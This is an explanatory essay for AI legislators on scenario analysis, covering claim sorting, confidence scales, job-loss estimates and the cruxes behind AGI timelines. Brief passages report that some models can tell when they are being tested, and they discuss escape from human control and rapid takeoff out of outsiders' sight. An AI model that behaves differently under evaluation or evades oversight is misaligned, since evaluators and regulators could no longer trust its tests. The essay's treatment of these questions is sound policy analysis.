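# Scenario analysis for AI regulators and legislators: keeping the known, the uncertain and the contested apart

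## What such an analysis is and why lawmakers need it

Scenario analysis is a way of planning for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. The analyst describes several plausible futures and asks how a plan would do in each. Military planners took it up in the 1950s, companies followed, and governments now use it for artificial intelligence (AI), where a law may have to last ten years while the technology changes every few months. The analysis is most useful to lawmakers when its author marks which statements are established, which are uncertain, and which informed people dispute.

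### A hundred million jobs

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would double the duration of US unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, as CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). A senator deciding how to vote on it will want to know how many jobs AI will destroy. A figure in circulation since autumn 2025 is nearly 100 million in the United States within ten years.

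The number comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report that Senator Bernie Sanders commissioned from the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The staff asked ChatGPT to go through the federal government's catalogue of job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. They ended up with exact job losses for each occupation, such as 3,310,372 fast food and counter workers and 1,309,563 registered nurses. A chatbot's guess about tasks cannot support seven significant figures, and a machine's ability to do a task does not mean an employer will cut the job.

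On the second page, the staff acknowledged that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and described the estimate as one potential future, in which companies push ahead aggressively. But they put the 100 million in their title without that caveat. Axios (2025) then ran the story under the headline *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* and mentioned ChatGPT's role a few lines further down. The report's opening pages also present official wage statistics, warnings from technology executives, and demands for a 32-hour week and a tax on robots in much the same tone.

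Economists have since looked for the job losses and mostly not found them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. In October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab still found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). The experts cited in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) call the picture far better than forecast.

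None of this refutes the staff's figure, which concerns the mid-2030s. But a senator who took the 100 million for a forecast would support Wyden's bill for a bad reason, and one who noticed where the number came from might reject the wage statistics too.

### Known, uncertain and contested

A claim is *known* when strong evidence supports it and informed people broadly agree on it. It needs a date and a scope. "As of October 2026, researchers had found no clear effect of AI on total US employment" is a known claim. Without the word "total", readers could overlook any effect on smaller groups, such as young writers, and the date keeps them from taking the claim as a prediction.

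Estimates of what AI can do can differ widely because they differ in scope. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents can complete software tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. Four months later, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gave a figure of 12 hours. A legislator who read both would suspect a mistake, but there is none, because the figures measure different things. The half hour refers to tasks that agents complete *reliably*, based on evidence from before December 2025. The 12 hours, from February 2026, is a time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a system completes half the time. By November 2026 METR, the organisation behind the measure, was reporting up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

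A question is *uncertain* when the evidence does not yet settle it and informed people agree on that. One example is why hiring of young workers has slowed in the occupations most exposed to AI. Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at the Mercatus think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out, so other economic causes could be at work. Better records could answer the question. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Palagashvili also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already file.

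A question is *contested* when informed people hold opposing positions on it because they differ over definitions, evidence, models or values. Bengio and colleagues report that economists are split on whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. They disagree largely because they use different models of the economy, and experience will probably narrow the disagreement. Sanders's staff propose that large companies give 20% of their stock to workers, and the disagreement over that proposal is about values. Even with perfect employment statistics up to 2040, the two sides would still disagree about what owners owe to workers, so somebody has to decide the question by vote.

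Labelling a question as uncertain or contested helps a lawmaker decide what to do next. Paying for more data may make sense when the facts are uncertain, but in a dispute over values it is often a way to avoid deciding. Politicians just as often make the opposite error of treating an open factual question as a party matter, with each side bringing its own experts and nobody paying for the survey that would have answered it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, calls for clarity about whether experts disagree over facts, models or values.

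Here is how four statements from the Sanders report come out.

| Statement | Basis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay of the "average American worker" has fallen by nearly $30 a week since 1973 | Official earnings series for private-sector production and nonsupervisory employees | Known, once the narrower group of workers is put back |
| AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years | ChatGPT's predictions about job tasks | A scenario, with no probability attached |
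| AI could push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | A warning in May 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | Contested, mainly over models |
| Congress should tax robots and use the money to help displaced workers | The staff's view of what is fair | Contested, mainly over values |

This sorting is harder than the table suggests. The advocacy group TechEquity read 28 of the most widely cited publications on AI and jobs, and its *AI & Jobs* puts 13 of them in one category: those finding that AI "is causing or will cause" significant displacement. That category combines an observation, which anyone can check against payroll data, with a prediction.

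Politicians sometimes dispute a well-established fact, such as human-caused climate change. Such a fact still counts as known, because the test is whether people who have studied the evidence agree. But the analyst should record the political dispute separately, since it affects whether a rule will pass and last. The analyst should also ask what the dispute is about. People who reject a finding sometimes object mainly to the remedy they expect to follow from it, and then it is more honest to argue about the remedy. Officials can also misuse the label by calling a claim known to end an argument that informed people are still having.

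### Scenarios, forecasts and risk assessments

A *forecast* is a statement of how likely a defined event is by a given date, such as "an 8% chance that US unemployment exceeds 10% in some month before 2031". Once the date has passed, anyone can see whether the event happened, and over many such forecasts they can check the forecaster's record. Amodei's warning has a range and a time window but no probability, so nobody can score it.

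A *scenario* is a coherent description of a plausible future, used to test plans. The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are and expects the real future to mix elements of several. Giving each scenario a percentage would make little sense, since they do not exclude one another. The weakness of a scenario is that readers supply the missing probability themselves, usually a high one if the story is vivid, which is roughly what happened with the 100 million jobs.

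Regulators' older method is *risk assessment*, in which they estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and often multiply the two. This works when there are enough past cases to count. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be calculated, as a fire insurer does from thousands of past fires, from uncertainty, which concerns events too singular for that. Later policy writers added *deep uncertainty*, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND defined in 2003 as a situation where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

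Suppose a wave of AI layoffs would cost the country $500 billion (the numbers here are invented). One group of economists puts the chance at 2%, which makes the expected loss $10 billion. Another puts it at 40%, which makes it $200 billion. Averaging the two probabilities gives 21% and an expected loss of $105 billion, which neither group believes. A senator deciding alone who finds the two groups equally credible could still reasonably use 21%, as a strict Bayesian would recommend. But legislators weigh the groups differently, and they won't pass a law based on a number that half of them reject. They may still agree on a bill that does tolerably well whichever group is right, and a scenario analysis is a search for such a bill.

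AI policy has plenty of both kinds of problem, sometimes on one subject. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) points out that we may know AI systems can help with certain cyber tasks without being able to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. The American Enterprise Institute essay *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* goes further, arguing that risk management does not suit generative AI at all, because such systems adapt continuously and vary without limit. That seems too sweeping, since a hospital can count a transcription tool's errors and treat them as an ordinary risk.

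Payroll records can help to explain why firms hired fewer young people in 2025. The Government Office for Science therefore makes a similar overstatement when it writes that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data", though this is fair for deep uncertainty about 2035.

Scenario analysis is about seventy years old. Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s so that officers would think through events for which no statistics existed. Planners at the oil company Shell, including Pierre Wack, brought the method into business around 1970. Their scenarios included a sharp rise in the oil price, and the method became famous when such a rise came in 1973.

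### Acting early and waiting

AI lawmakers in particular need scenario analysis because they face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), written for the United Nations, emphasizes the danger of waiting, since clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

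METR reported in November 2026 that AI systems' time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold while a bill spent a year in Congress.

Some argue that the dilemma should not delay action. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for helping workers now because uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for inaction. In *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (2024), Macgillivray, a former Biden administration official, also argues that governments should act, but says they should avoid rules that depend on one particular answer to an open question.

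Wyden's bill comes close to meeting that condition. The longer benefits start only if the jobless rate jumps, so Congress need not settle today who is right about the 2030s. But lawmakers can find a gap in the bill by considering a second scenario, without estimating its probability. In this scenario, firms lay off hardly anyone but stop hiring beginners. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce group EmployIndy, told the July hearing that the greatest long-term risk was damage to the career paths on which workers gain experience, rather than widespread unemployment. The jobless rate might then barely move, so the longer benefits might never start. Even if they did, a graduate who never found a job would get nothing, because US unemployment benefits generally go to people who have lost one.

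### Drafting a statute and applying one

Legislators and regulators need different things from the same analysis. Statutes take a long time to write and amend. The bill on workforce data entered the Senate in December 2025, and its sponsors were still asking for support at the end of July 2026. Whoever drafts a statute therefore needs scenarios that reach years ahead and early warning of any definition that a change in the technology could make meaningless. Above all, the drafter needs to see the contested questions of value set out plainly, because settling them is the legislature's job and an agency has no mandate to do it for the country. Sarma and colleagues note that two people who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently.

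A regulator starts work after the legislature has made the main value choices, and has limited powers to carry them out. It mainly needs the current facts, with dates, and a record of evidence that will hold up in court if a company sues. Uncertainties are also easier to deal with at this stage, because an agency can demand data, run tests and revise its guidance much faster than a parliament can amend a law.

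Macgillivray uses American fuel economy as an example of the two working well together. In 1975 Congress did not know whether carmakers could meet the efficiency standards it was creating. It set targets and left the means to industry and the Department of Transportation, which also advised Congress on what was realistic. Real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022. But political pressure kept the standards flat from 1985 to 2011, which shows that the power to update a rule may go unused.

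### The order of work

The analyst first sorts the claims into known, uncertain and contested, then looks for the crux of each important dispute, the specific question whose answer would change at least one side's position. The analyst then builds a few scenarios around the uncertainties that matter most and tests the draft rule in each. Drafters turn the results into legal provisions, including triggers, which are levels of an observable indicator at which a review or change of the rule begins. Finally, someone has to write up the analysis so that even a two-page summary or a headline keeps the three categories distinct, and revisit it when the facts change.

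## Sorting claims by evidence and agreement

Sentences in policy reports often contain more than one claim, and an analyst has to separate them before labelling any. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some AI-exposed occupations, "such as writing". Their full section on labour bases this on two separate findings. Several studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Another found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. The section has nothing on young writers in particular, so a legislator who created a training grant for them would be relying on a claim that appears only in the summary.

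The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Break the issue into single claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false.
2. Give every claim a date and a scope, meaning the period, place and group of people that the data cover.
3. Rate the evidence: how much there is, how good it is, and whether the studies point the same way.
4. Rate the agreement among people who have studied the question, including people outside the team doing the rating.
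5. Assign a category. If the claim does not count as known, find out whether the experts at least agree that the question is open, because that separates an uncertain question from a contested one.
6. Write down the reason for the label, with the sources, so that someone else can check it.

For a claim about what is fair there is little evidence to rate, and disagreement among informed people is enough to make it contested.

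Climate scientists, ecologists and intelligence agencies have systems that help with the later steps. None of them records whether experts agree that a question is open, so an analyst cannot translate their labels directly into the three categories.

### The climate panel's grid

The best-known system belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. Its three working groups used different scales in the fourth assessment, so *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them a common one.

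IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high, which rises with both evidence and agreement. This takes judgement, and two teams may reasonably assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only the two ratings, without a confidence level. Confidence is not a probability, which the IPCC expresses on a separate scale.

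The separate ratings for evidence and agreement are more useful to a lawmaker than the confidence level. A finding can have medium confidence because only a few studies exist, though everyone accepts them, or because many exist and experts interpret them differently. A legislator might fund research in the first case but would do better to hear from experts on both sides in the second. An analyst who uses the system should therefore publish both ratings and treat the confidence level as optional.

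Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to be only as precise as the evidence allows. Authors who know only the direction of an effect should state just that. With better evidence, they should give an order of magnitude, then a range, and finally a probability distribution. If the effect could go either way, they should explain what would push it up or down. AI's effect on total employment in 2035, for example, could go either way, though there is already good evidence about the direction for young workers in exposed jobs.

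They also want separate ratings when one finding depends on another. For example, an economist might be fairly sure that law firms would stop hiring juniors if AI could run a whole case unaided, but quite unsure that AI will be able to do so by 2030. A single rating would hide one of these judgments.

Two of their other rules are easy to copy. Team members write down their own ratings before the group talks, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors may state the finding as fact. Doing the same in a brief helps readers see which matters are settled, which they can't do if everything is hedged.

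### The biodiversity panel's four boxes

IPBES, which does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate, reduced the grid to four categories. In its guide for authors, a finding is *well established* if a comprehensive synthesis or multiple independent studies agree on it. It is *established but incomplete* if there is general agreement but few studies, or if the studies address the question imprecisely. It is *unresolved* if multiple independent studies reach conflicting conclusions, and *inconclusive* if there is little or no evidence, in which case the claim may be speculation.

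IPBES distinguishes "unresolved" claims from "inconclusive" ones, though most people would use the words interchangeably. The effect of AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional engagement, on loneliness is unresolved. Bengio and colleagues report that some studies link heavy use to increased loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable social effect. They also mention the idea that many small losses of personal autonomy could add up to disruption across society, and call it highly speculative. IPBES would call this idea inconclusive, as it would any claim with major gaps in the knowledge behind it.

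The two panels' terms line up with the three categories roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Agreement | IPCC | IPBES | Usual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | High | A confidence level, normally high | Well established | Known |
| Limited | High | A confidence level if possible | Established but incomplete | Uncertain |
| Robust | Low | A confidence level if possible | Unresolved | Contested |
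| Limited | Low | The two ratings only | Inconclusive | Uncertain |

Only the top row can be applied without further judgement. Studies of AI companions conflict, so IPBES would call the question unresolved, but researchers describe the evidence as early and mixed, which makes it uncertain. A question can also be contested when there is little evidence. Nobody can yet have direct evidence about AI systems far more capable than today's, but experts hold firmly opposed views on whether people could control them.

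"Established but incomplete" claims are hard to sort for another reason. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they started using it. Even if every expert accepts the result, one study is not strong evidence about clinicians in general. The analyst can split the claim, labelling it known that the study found the drop and uncertain whether clinicians elsewhere lose skill in the same way. Many claims based on AI evidence need to be split like this.

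IPBES tells its authors to avoid the terms "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible, by rewording findings in terms of what is known. The result is clearer, but following this advice would be a mistake in a brief for lawmakers, who need to see the disputed statements that enough rewording will remove. IPBES does warn its authors against leaving out controversial, low-probability events for the sake of consensus.

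### Information, assumptions and judgments

American intelligence agencies sort statements by where they came from. Their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was badly wrong and, according to the National Intelligence University, used confidence language that nobody had explained. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well the agencies' products express uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) followed in 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), since amended, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

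Analysts must distinguish information from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgment is a conclusion the analyst draws from the information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends critically on an assumption, the analyst must state that assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

The estimate of nearly 100 million lost American jobs is much easier to assess when its information, assumption and judgment are separated. The information is ChatGPT's predictions about which tasks machines could do. The assumption is that employers cut a job when a machine can do enough of its tasks. The judgment is the 100 million figure, which has no support without that assumption.

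This sorting does not determine whether a claim is known, uncertain or contested. Information, such as an AI company's account of its own safety tests, need not be known in this report's sense, because a source may be mistaken or lying. ODNI wants analysts to describe each source's access, motivation and possible bias. A judgment can be as well established as any scientific finding. The directive is therefore most useful at the sixth step, when the analyst records the reason for a label, because disputes often depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down.

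ODNI also requires analysts to tell their customers about significant differences between agencies, and not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Committee staff could also use the second rule, because "uncertain" is the safest label for an official to choose, and a brief in which everything is uncertain is useless.

### What the AI panels mark

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) does not systematically mark scientific consensus or disagreement, although the 40 experts who wrote it have a mandate to document both. Each chapter has a "main takeaway" and a list of "key points", with references but no ratings of evidence or agreement. According to a disclaimer, the content represents a broad consensus and no member is expected to endorse every point, but readers cannot tell which points some members reject.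 The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, so there is time to add ratings.

The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including labour-market effects and whether governance instruments work. Most of these are uncertain questions, but one is contested. The panel explains that economic forecasts diverge because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and whether new tasks appear.

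The document marks disagreement best in its handling of those forecasts. Conservative estimates have AI adding less than 1% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. In one full-automation scenario, output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The panel then gives the median from a large survey of economists and other experts, 1.2% a year by 2030, so readers can see where informed opinion clusters. According to a footnote, most of the disagreement was *within* scenarios, meaning that experts who assumed the same speed of AI progress still gave widely different forecasts. A legislator could learn more from that footnote than from the range, because it means better predictions of AI's capabilities would settle little of the disagreement.

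Elsewhere the lack of ratings causes some problems. The panel compares a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark. It calls the difference evidence that the same technology can have different outcomes under different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from both countries, neither of which found a discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. Part of the difference may come from comparing young workers in one country with a much wider group in the other. The panel would probably have noticed this if it had been required to rate the evidence for its explanation.

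Bengio and colleagues do not rate their labour-market findings on a scale either, but they make the analyst's job easier. They say when economists disagree and why, and they state that their evidence dates from before December 2025. The section on labour, like the one on human autonomy, has a passage headed "Evidence gaps". The main gap for labour is that few data show who actually uses AI at work. Most studies rely on an occupation's "exposure", a measure of how far AI could in principle perform or assist with its tasks.

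### One paragraph, claim by claim

The labour-market paragraph in their executive summary opens with a prediction that AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. The prediction has no date, so nobody could ever show it to be wrong, and the analyst should either add a date or leave the claim out. It has already partly come true in software. The United Nations panel mentions reports that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code.

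The paragraph's last sentence begins with the finding of no effect on overall employment, which late-2026 evidence supports. In October, the Yale Budget Lab still saw no clear sign of an effect. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France the same month, that firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from others in total employment. The claim counts as known if the analyst words it carefully, as a finding of no clear effect in studies from rich countries rather than proof that there is none.

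Stable total employment can also hide large job losses in a small group. Suppose, for illustration, that young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of all employees. If their employment fell by 16% and employment elsewhere did not rise to offset this, total employment would fall by about 0.3%, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% in relative terms, while that of experienced workers remained stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised the paper in August 2026, and press coverage such as Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that the main result held up. Bergeaud and colleagues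 found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hires of young people since the end of 2022 had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Fewer contracts also ended, which helps to explain why total employment barely changed.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. This result and the findings above can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because they measure different things. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed in the survey, but as a missing young programmer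 in the payroll data.

What caused the decline is a separate claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a bad year at one company cannot explain it, and the result held when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. A shock that hit the same occupations across many firms might still explain it. The claim can be labelled uncertain, even though Fairlie and Wu describe the impact of AI on graduates as hotly debated, because both teams treat the matter as open. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write only that their facts are "consistent with" an effect of AI, and Fairlie and Wu take what they call an agnostic approach to its timing.

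The remaining claim is that economists are divided over the future. Their division is known, but the question that divides them is contested. The sorted paragraph follows.

| Claim, with date and scope | Evidence | Agreement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2026 researchers had found no clear effect of AI on total US employment | Robust | High | Known |
| From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed US occupations fell relative to that in other occupations | Medium to robust | High on direction, lower on size | Known, for the direction |
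| AI caused most of that fall | Medium | Medium; both sides treat it as open | Uncertain |
| AI will greatly reduce total US employment by 2035 | Limited | Low | Contested, mainly over models |

Another analyst might rate some of these cells differently, so it would help to have a second person rate them before seeing the first analyst's ratings.

### Common errors

False balance means presenting two positions as equals when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one. A summary of the growth forecasts could give one paragraph to the tenfold rise in output and one to the gain of under 1%, and readers would conclude that economists are evenly split. Reporting the median prevents this. The brief should still include the minority view, since minorities are sometimes right, but it should state how much support that view has.

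The opposite error is to mistake consensus on a narrow panel for agreement in the field. IPBES tells authors to judge agreement across the literature and among experts, "not just across the author team". This advice has some force for AI, because the same people write many of the assessments. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations panel, and at least two other scientists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, advised on the first and sit on the second. The panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly. A legislator therefore learns less from agreement between the two documents than from agreement between two independent assessments.

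Officials also tend to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue, and in the same sentence that systematic studies are lacking. Quoted alone, the first half sounds like a finding of safety. How reassuring a negative result is depends on how likely the research was to detect harm. Suppose a regulator thinks a product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a study finds no harm. If the study had a 95% chance of detecting real harm and no chance of a false alarm, the probability of harm drops from 50% to about 5%. If it had only a 20% chance of detecting harm, the probability drops only to 44%. Tests of AI models may also miss dangerous abilities because some models can tell when they are being tested.

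Finally, claims lose their dates and scope as people pass them on. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of escaping human control. Their evidence ended in November 2025, so a witness who repeats the sentence at a hearing in December 2026 is talking about models at least a year old. This can also happen within a single document. In the United Nations panel's chapter on the economy, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. In its executive summary, the figure is "over 60%", the starting year is 1945, and the country is omitted. The panel also describes its 1.2% productivity figure as AI's contribution in the main text but as total productivity growth in the footnote. A lawmaker who used the figure to estimate future tax revenue would need to know which description is correct.

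## Taking a dispute apart

Suppose two economists testify on Wyden's bill. One says AI threatens mass unemployment and Congress must act, and the other calls the bill unnecessary. They may mean different things by "mass unemployment". One may have seen company data that the other hasn't. They may agree about what AI can do but expect employers to respond differently. Or both may expect 8% unemployment, but only one thinks that is bad enough to justify the bill. A senator who knows only that the question is contested can't tell whether it needs a definition, a survey, a rule that works however employers respond, or a vote.

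### Four kinds of disagreement

A dispute over words disappears when people stop using the word, so the test is to ban the word and ask each side what it expects to happen. If the economists replace "mass unemployment" with "a jobless rate above 10% for a year" and then give the same odds, they never disagreed about the future. A lawmaker can deal with such a dispute by writing a definition into the bill. Experts can advise on whether what it describes can be measured, but the right definition depends on what the bill is for.

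In a dispute over facts, the sides differ about something that observation could settle. The test is to give both the same information and see whether their views converge. In December 2007, shortly before the worst of the financial crisis, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw a roughly 15% chance that the US economy would shrink. A survey of professional forecasters showed little risk of that. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, attribute the gap to what the New York staff could see from dealing daily with large trading firms and supervising the biggest banks. A legislature can respond to such a dispute by paying for data or requiring whoever holds it to disclose it.

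People who agree on all the facts may still have different models of how the world works. A lawmaker can test for this by giving both sides the same assumption and comparing their answers. For example, she could ask two economists what the unemployment rate would be in 2032 if an AI system could do a week of office work unaided by 2028. If they agree, their dispute was about whether such a system will arrive. If one says 5% and the other 15%, they disagree about how employers would respond. Macroeconomists can run this test on a large scale because an open archive holds more than 150 of their models in a common format, and anyone can simulate the same economic shock in each. Lawmakers can't settle a dispute over models by voting, and new data will help only where the models make different predictions. They can ask each side to name such a prediction, and meanwhile look for a rule that is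 tolerable under both models.

A dispute is over values if both sides would still want different laws after accepting the same forecast in every detail. Such a dispute should be settled by a vote. One example is the proposal by Sanders's staff to give workers company stock.

Most real disputes mix disagreements about facts, models and values. Adrian and colleagues divide disagreement among central bankers into three parts that roughly match these: which shocks have hit the economy or are coming, how those shocks spread through it, and how to rank the outcomes. A single forecast mixes them together, because someone who particularly fears inflation may give a number that reflects the fear as well as the evidence. A full range of outcomes with probabilities makes the fear and the evidence easier to tell apart. Committee staff could therefore ask a witness for that range and its probabilities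 before asking what Congress should do.

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, draws a related distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity in *Keep It Complex* (2010). Uncertainty means much the same to him as to Knight, that nobody can calculate the odds. Under ambiguity, people disagree about which outcomes matter, how to describe them, and whether they count as benefits or harms. Ambiguity can persist after the event. In 2035, two people might look at the same graduate working in a shop, and one might see a casualty of AI while the other sees a person with a job. Disputes over facts and models mostly involve uncertainty, while those over words and values involve ambiguity. Stirling wants advisers to give several answers and to state the assumptions and values that lead to each.

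### Three cruxes about general AI

The timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a good subject for these tests because informed estimates differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

Some of the disagreement is over words. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap in two ways. In their summary they say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Elsewhere they treat the gap as a framing effect, meaning that researchers answer differently when the wording changes. They also define high-level machine intelligence inconsistently, once as machines that outperform humans at every task and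 once as systems that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Before quoting either year in a hearing, it helps to look up the question that the researchers answered. The answers are also three years old, and between the 2022 and 2023 surveys the median for high-level machine intelligence had already moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation 48 years earlier.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the rest of the disagreement to three cruxes.

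The capability crux is whether today's methods can reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether AGI requires a fundamentally new approach. Those who think scaling is enough point out that performance has improved predictably as models grew by several orders of magnitude. Critics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. Good training text is also finite, and by one estimate developers will exhaust the public supply sometime between 2026 and 2032. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both camps predict higher benchmark scores, so a better test is whether the models improve at problems unlike any in their training data.

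Some evidence of that kind has since appeared. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem open since 1991. The models had no existing proof to copy, which counts against the view that such systems can only recombine what they have read. A critic can still reply that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers.

The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy once it existed. Those who expect rapid change argue that very capable systems could solve their own deployment problems and that competition would force firms to adopt them. Others expect regulation, liability and the time it takes to reorganise firms to slow adoption, as they did with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity in American factories. The evidence so far is mixed. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. But in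 a trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that current statistics can settle this crux. Weak economic effects are consistent with slow diffusion, but also with the early years of a technology that later transforms everything. Surveys of AI use at work are still worth funding because they help with today's questions, but they probably won't show which camp is right about AGI.

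The takeoff crux is how fast AI would improve after matching humans at key cognitive tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. On the gradual view, improvement takes years and each step has visible effects before the next. On the rapid view, AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside a company before it releases anything. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to keep progress slow for a decade or more. The terms can mislead, because the AI researcher Paul Christiano used "slow" takeoff to mean that the economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

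The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. But companies may have to automate more and more just to maintain their current pace, so a regulator would also need to see how much progress results. The companies hold the best records of both, and Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing them with regulators or independent evaluators. A legislature could do more to obtain evidence on this crux than on the other two, by requiring companies to report it.

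### Asking the opponents themselves

Deriving cruxes from published arguments, as Sarma and colleagues did, does not show whether the answers would change anyone's mind. The best way to find out is to ask the people who disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to establish what evidence would change each person's mind.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range predictions) and two subject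 experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

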